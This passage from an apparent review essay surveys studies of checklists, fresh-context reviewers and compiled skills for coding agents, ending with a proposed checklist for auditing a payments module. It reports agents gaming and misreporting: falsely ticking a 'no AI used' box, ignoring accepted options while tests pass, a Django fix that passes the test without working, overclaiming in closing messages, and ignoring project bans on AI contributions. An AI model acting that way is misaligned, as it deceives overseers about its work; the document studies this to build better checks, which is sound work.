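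Some other studies mainly vary how detailed the guidance is. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models revise their answers with and without a checklist. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared specific procedures with generic advice of the same length.

Other studies mainly vary who or what is in control. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) moved the review to a new session. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) had a program run the steps of a skill. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quoted rules to agents and, separately, pointed out violations. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic feedback with a second review. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller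 and Heymann, 2026) used both a checklist and independent audits but had no comparison group.

| Comparison | How specific | Who checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-audit experiment: self-check or external checklist | Generic, then itemised | The agent, with or without an outside list | Detail and the source of the list |
| Lee and colleagues: revision without or with the full list | Generic, then itemised | The same model | Detail |
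| Lee and colleagues: revision without a list or with the failed items named | Generic, then itemised | The same model, then a separate judge | Both |
| Zhai and colleagues: generic advice or specific procedures | Generic, then specific | The same agent | Detail, before the work starts |
| Gao: ordinary or checklist instructions | Generic, then itemised | The same agent | Detail, before the work starts |
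| Yang and colleagues: rule quoted or violation pointed out | Specific in both | The agent, then an outside judge | Checker and timing |
| *Cross-Context Review*: second review in the old or a new session | Generic in both | The same session, then a fresh one | Checker, and the language of the review |
| Dantanarayana and colleagues: skill as text or as a program | Itemised in both | The agent, then a program | Who controls the steps |
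| Gao: second review or automatic feedback | Generic, then itemised | A model, then a program | Both |
| Shafique and colleagues: checklist and audits | Itemised | Fresh-context reviewers and programs | No comparison |

### Revising an answer with and without a list

RefineBench has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with 9.9 questions on average. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the checklist, and the answer passes only if it satisfies every item. After its first answer, a model has four more turns to revise.

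Revising without a list improved results very little. Over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose by 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 0.1. After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens and mostly confirmed what it had already written. Law was a partial exception, because Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there.

Lee and colleagues also tried two ways of using the list. In one, the model received the whole list and had to work out which items its answer failed. In the other, GPT-4.1 checked the answer and the model received only the failed items.

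| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no list | Fifth turn, full list | Fifth turn, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The full list raised Gemini's final pass rate by 44.5 points, even though the model was checking its own answer. Telling it which items had failed added another 19 points, a rough measure of what a separate checker contributed. The corresponding gains for Llama were 43.6 and 21.5 points. For both models, the full list helped more than the separate checker.

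The gains look large partly because an answer fails if any one item fails. With ten independent items, raising the success rate on each from about 89% to 97% would be enough to lift the pass rate from 31% to 76%.

When told which items they had failed, 11 of the 34 models passed more than 90% of the problems by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 30.1%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

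The feedback named the same items that GPT-4.1 then graded. A near-perfect score therefore shows that a model can fix a defect once told about it, but not that the answer improved in other ways. To test whether it did, the researchers disclosed only half of each list. Models fixed most of the disclosed items but still struggled with the others, so the list didn't make them more careful in general.

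These lists also differ from a skill in that they could give the model information that was not in the question. The researchers produced most of them by giving several models the problem and its reference answer, then correcting the results by hand. In the payments audit, the agent has already read that every finding needs a line number, and the list only repeats it. Repeating a known requirement may help less than supplying a new one.

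### Specific instructions given before the work

Detailed guidance has worked less well when agents receive it at the start. Zhai and colleagues asked agents to write formal specifications for 31 small programs in a language whose operators had changed meaning, so that a minus sign might mean addition. Every agent received the full acceptance rules. Some also received 2,145 tokens of generic advice on planning and checking, and others received specific procedures of the same length that experts had developed from earlier failures.

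| Model | Rules only | With generic advice | With specific procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect either, because the 95% interval for Luna's advantage over generic advice runs from −6.5 to 35.5 percentage points. The DeepSeek agents had a budget of ten cents per attempt. They reached it in 23 of 31 attempts with the specific procedures and in 14 in each of the other conditions, so the procedures may have used money the agents needed for the task.

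Gao had a similar result on software repairs with two small models. The models completed two of 12 repairs with ordinary instructions and one of 12 with checklist instructions, but the sample is far too small to show a difference.

The model received the RefineBench lists after its first answer, when it had something to compare them with. This timing may explain why the lists helped more, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Giving the same list to some agents before the work and to others afterwards would test this explanation directly.

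### Quoting a rule and pointing out a violation

Many open-source projects now have rules for contributions made with AI. Some ban these contributions, while others require the contributor to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a step to a person. Yang and colleagues tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 projects with such rules.

Without help, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, so most violations in those runs happened because the agents had not found the rule. Two further conditions removed that problem by adding text to AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start. One added a sentence reminding the agent to comply with the project's AI policy, and the other quoted the rule.

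In a fourth condition, the agent first worked without help. If a judge then found a violation, the agent received one message naming the violated clause and asking for a correction. The percentages for this condition include runs that had complied from the start.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use: no help | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
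| Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Violation pointed out | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run required checks: no help | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Violation pointed out | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuse banned work: no help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
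| Violation pointed out | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

The reminder raised disclosure for two agents, and the quotation raised it for three. Most cells have 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

The rule about required checks is the one most like a step in a skill, such as re-running the validation script. Quoting the rule made almost no difference. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 8% of runs when the rule was in its context from the start, but every time after it received a message that it had not run them. The agent could run the checks and did not refuse to, but it usually needed someone to point out that they were missing.

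This is good evidence that restating a rule doesn't replace checking the result. It doesn't show which part of the message mattered, because the message came at the end, contained a verdict and asked for a response. Sending a reminder at the same point without a verdict would help separate the verdict's effect from the others. The same judge also gave the feedback and the final grade, whereas a checker in ordinary use would sometimes be wrong.

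Bans on AI contributions were different, because even a correct verdict seldom changed the outcome. When told that the project did not accept AI contributions and asked to withdraw, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers' explanation is that agents readily add to finished work but resist undoing it. Another possible explanation is that the user had asked the agent to fix the issue, so the ban, unlike the other rules, conflicted with the task itself. Either way, a project that wants its ban followed has to enforce it with something other than the agent, such as an automated block on merging.

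### Reviewers who did not do the work

A reviewer in a new session can't inherit the mistaken assumptions the agent built up while working. *Cross-Context Review* tested this by giving a new session the finished work without the conversation that produced it. Review in the new session outperformed repeated review in the original session. There was no evidence that repeating the review improved on a single review (p = 0.11), so looking again doesn't seem to explain the advantage. However, the new-session and repeated reviews differed in language, which leaves some doubt about the cause.

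A fresh-context reviewer doesn't see the requirements in the original conversation. If it receives only the payments report, without SKILL.md, it can't tell that every finding needs a line number. It may find errors that the agent overlooked and still approve a report that violates the skill. It therefore needs a list of requirements more than the original agent does.

Shafique and colleagues combined an external checklist with an independent check. Using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, they built new versions of ten Linux utilities from the published manuals. One agent turned each manual into a checklist with an entry for every documented behaviour, then wrote tests from the checklist. Later agents designed and wrote the program. An auditor that started with a clean context compared the program with the manual, the checklist and the tests. It could accept the program, return it for repair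 or refer an ambiguity to a person.

Small utilities usually needed only a few audits, but larger ones needed many, and *make*, which builds software from source files, needed more than 20. Later auditors found defects that earlier ones had missed, including a defect involving a *grep* option that four audits had missed. These results show that a single clean-context audit leaves many defects in a large program, but without a comparison group, they can't show that independent audits worked better than self-review.

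A model reviewer can find defects that a program can't. Zhai and colleagues prepared 24 packages, each with code, a specification and a machine-checked proof. They planted a defect in half of them while keeping all the proofs valid. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean packages. One defective package had an extra rule that bypassed the faulty code and asserted the right result. With only 12 defective packages, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%, and planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.

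A more specific check does not always work better than a general one. In one of Gao's experiments, a model had to choose a candidate patch and predict how three candidates would do on three tests. Three of 16 attempts were entirely correct. Feedback from a program that flagged conflicts with recorded test results raised this to six, and so did an ordinary second review. The program's feedback reduced the number of conflicts, but the other errors remained.

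### Turning the skill into a program

Dantanarayana and colleagues had a program run the procedure instead of checking for missing steps afterwards. Their compiler, SIGIL, uses a model to extract each requirement from a skill, along with the passage it comes from and the conditions in which it applies. SIGIL calls a model again to look for omissions. It then generates a program that runs the steps in the required order and calls a model where the skill requires judgement.

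One of the skills, which covers health data, requires the agent to confirm that an outside company has signed a data-protection agreement before sending it any patient information. In the compiled version, a model decides whether the text contains patient information, and if it does, the program blocks the transfer unless the agreement is valid. The agent can't forget this check, but if the model misclassifies the text, the program will still act on the wrong answer.

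The researchers tested 11 skills for regulatory, scientific and clinical work with four models, running each of 33 tasks three times. Agents that read SKILL.md met an average of 26% to 54% of the requirements, depending on the model, while the compiled versions met 96% to 100%. Improving the text helped far less, as an automatic method that rewrote the skills over 45 trials, with feedback on which requirements the agent had missed, raised GPT-4o's adherence only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

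These adherence scores depend on GPT-5's judgment of every requirement. GPT-5 received the compiled program's code as well as the record of the run. The scoring rules prohibited automatic credit for steps that appeared in the code, but their presence there could still have influenced GPT-5's judgments. The paper does not report how often those judgments matched people's.

The perfect scores are also open to some doubt. When Claude Opus 5 compiled the skills, about 84% of the requirements became part of the program's structure, and the rest remained instructions to the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, still scored 100% over 99 runs. Shorter and more focused requests may have made those instructions easy to follow, but a lenient judge would produce the same result.

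Evidence that doesn't depend on the judge is more modest. On SkillsBench's 87 tasks, which programs grade by outcome, compiled skills raised the average share of checks passed by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. These scores measure whether the work succeeded rather than whether the agent followed the skill, but they make it unlikely that the benefit is only a product of GPT-5's judging.

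If a program compiled from a skill leaves out a step, it will skip that step in every run, while an agent reading the original skill might still carry it out in some runs. The versions compiled by GPT-5.6-Sol left out 2.5% of the requirements. Someone should therefore compare the compiled program with the skill before relying on it, and again whenever the skill changes.

### Objections to checklists

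A checklist covers only what its author thought of. The half-disclosed lists in RefineBench show this, as does the new version of *make*, which passed all the agent-written tests and more than 20 audits but at first could build little more than a simple C program. Using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages exposed the missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug. This limit matters less for lost requirements, because the skill already states what the agent must do. For everything else, a team needs to use the output as its customer would and ask the reviewer at least one open-ended question.

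An agent can also tick an item without doing the work behind it. The new version of *less*, a program for reading text files, accepted eleven options and then ignored them. This went unnoticed through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Yang and colleagues likewise found agents that ticked a box stating that no AI had been used, and others that disclosed using AI but named the wrong company's model.

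Asking for evidence instead of a yes makes it harder for an agent to tick off steps it hasn't done, provided that something checks the evidence. An agent can also tick an item correctly but give a false explanation for it. Gao had two models interpret recorded test results in 128 trials. They gave 122 verdicts, all correct, but only 95 of the 128 responses also reported the facts correctly and claimed no more than the evidence supported. Sixteen misreported the facts, and another 11 overstated the evidence.

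Checking takes time and money, though basic checking can be cheap. Grading Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in RefineBench cost three to four cents per problem across all turns. Repeated repairs and false alarms take more time and money. One auditor of *grep* wrongly objected to how the program handled a negative number. The coding agent changed the correct behaviour, and the next auditor had to have the change reversed. Programs can check most items on a list for an audit report at little cost, which leaves the model reviewer with fewer questions and fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Requiring the reviewer to cite the rule behind each objection would also make mistaken objections easier to catch.

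The hardest objection to answer is that work can pass a checklist without doing what the task requires. Gao describes a model's attempt to fix a Django bug in which the flush command, which should immediately send waiting output, had no effect. The model made the program flush after every write but left the command itself broken. The official test wrote some text, gave the command, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had occurred, so the flushes from the writes were enough to pass it. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the command, the repair failed. It also introduced a new error for outputs that don't support flushing.

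Checklist items work better when they describe what the user wanted. "The command caused a flush" does this, whereas "a flush occurred" could be true because of some other action. In the payments audit, an agent can satisfy "every finding has a line number" with any number, so the checklist also needs an item on whether the line shows the defect. Checking that takes judgement, so these changes don't fully answer the objection.

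### A checklist for the payments audit

The list below expands the skill's five requirements into items that somebody can check separately. It also covers editing drift and problems the skill doesn't mention. The evidence comes from files and tool records, because agents often claim in their closing messages to have done more than they did.

| Item | Evidence required | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
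| 1. The list of files in scope is complete | The list beside the module's actual contents | A program compares them, and the user settles exclusions |
| 2. The agent opened every file on the list | Tool results that together contain each file's full text | A program |
| 3. Every finding cites a real line | File, line number and the quoted text, matched against the source | A program |
| 4. The cited line supports the finding | A short explanation of how the code produces the defect | A fresh-context reviewer |
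| 5. No source file changed | Digital fingerprints from before and after the audit | A program |
| 6. Every field has a permitted entry | The report compared with the skill's list of fields and values | A program |
| 7. Each severity rating is justified | The part of the severity scale that applies, and the facts that meet it | A fresh-context reviewer |
| 8. Later edits removed or altered nothing by accident | Every difference from the last validated version, with a reason | A program lists the differences, and a fresh-context reviewer judges the reasons |
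| 9. The validation script passed on this version | The script's output and the fingerprint of the report it checked | A program |
| 10. The report has no serious problem outside items 1 to 9 | Any problem found, with its location in the report or code | A fresh-context reviewer, with a person deciding disputes |

The harness should keep this list outside the conversation, where compaction can't delete it. The programs run first. The reviewer then receives the report, the source files, the skill and the list, but not the conversation in which the agent wrote the report. Items 2 and 5 don't need the reviewer.

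When a checklist item fails, the agent should receive that item and the evidence, not a general request to try again. After the agent corrects the report, every check that depends on it has to run again on the new version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tying each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment in which the check ran. Otherwise, a pass from an older validation script could be mistaken for one from the current script.

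The same monograph distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. If an advisory review ends in rejection, the agent can still deliver the report. The harness should instead withhold the report until the required items pass. If the agent and reviewer still disagree after a set number of rounds, a person should receive the report with the unresolved items marked.

Suppose the first complete draft has eleven findings, and findings four and nine have no line number. The program rejects item 3 and lists both findings. The agent adds the two line numbers, and the program confirms that those lines exist. The reviewer reads the code and sees that the line cited for finding nine is only a comment, so item 4 fails. The agent changes the citation to the line that issues a refund twice. Comparing the versions shows that the agent also changed the severity of finding nine from "high" to "medium"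 in this edit, without explanation. The agent restores the rating, the corrected file passes the validation script, and the reviewer checks finding nine again before the harness releases the report.
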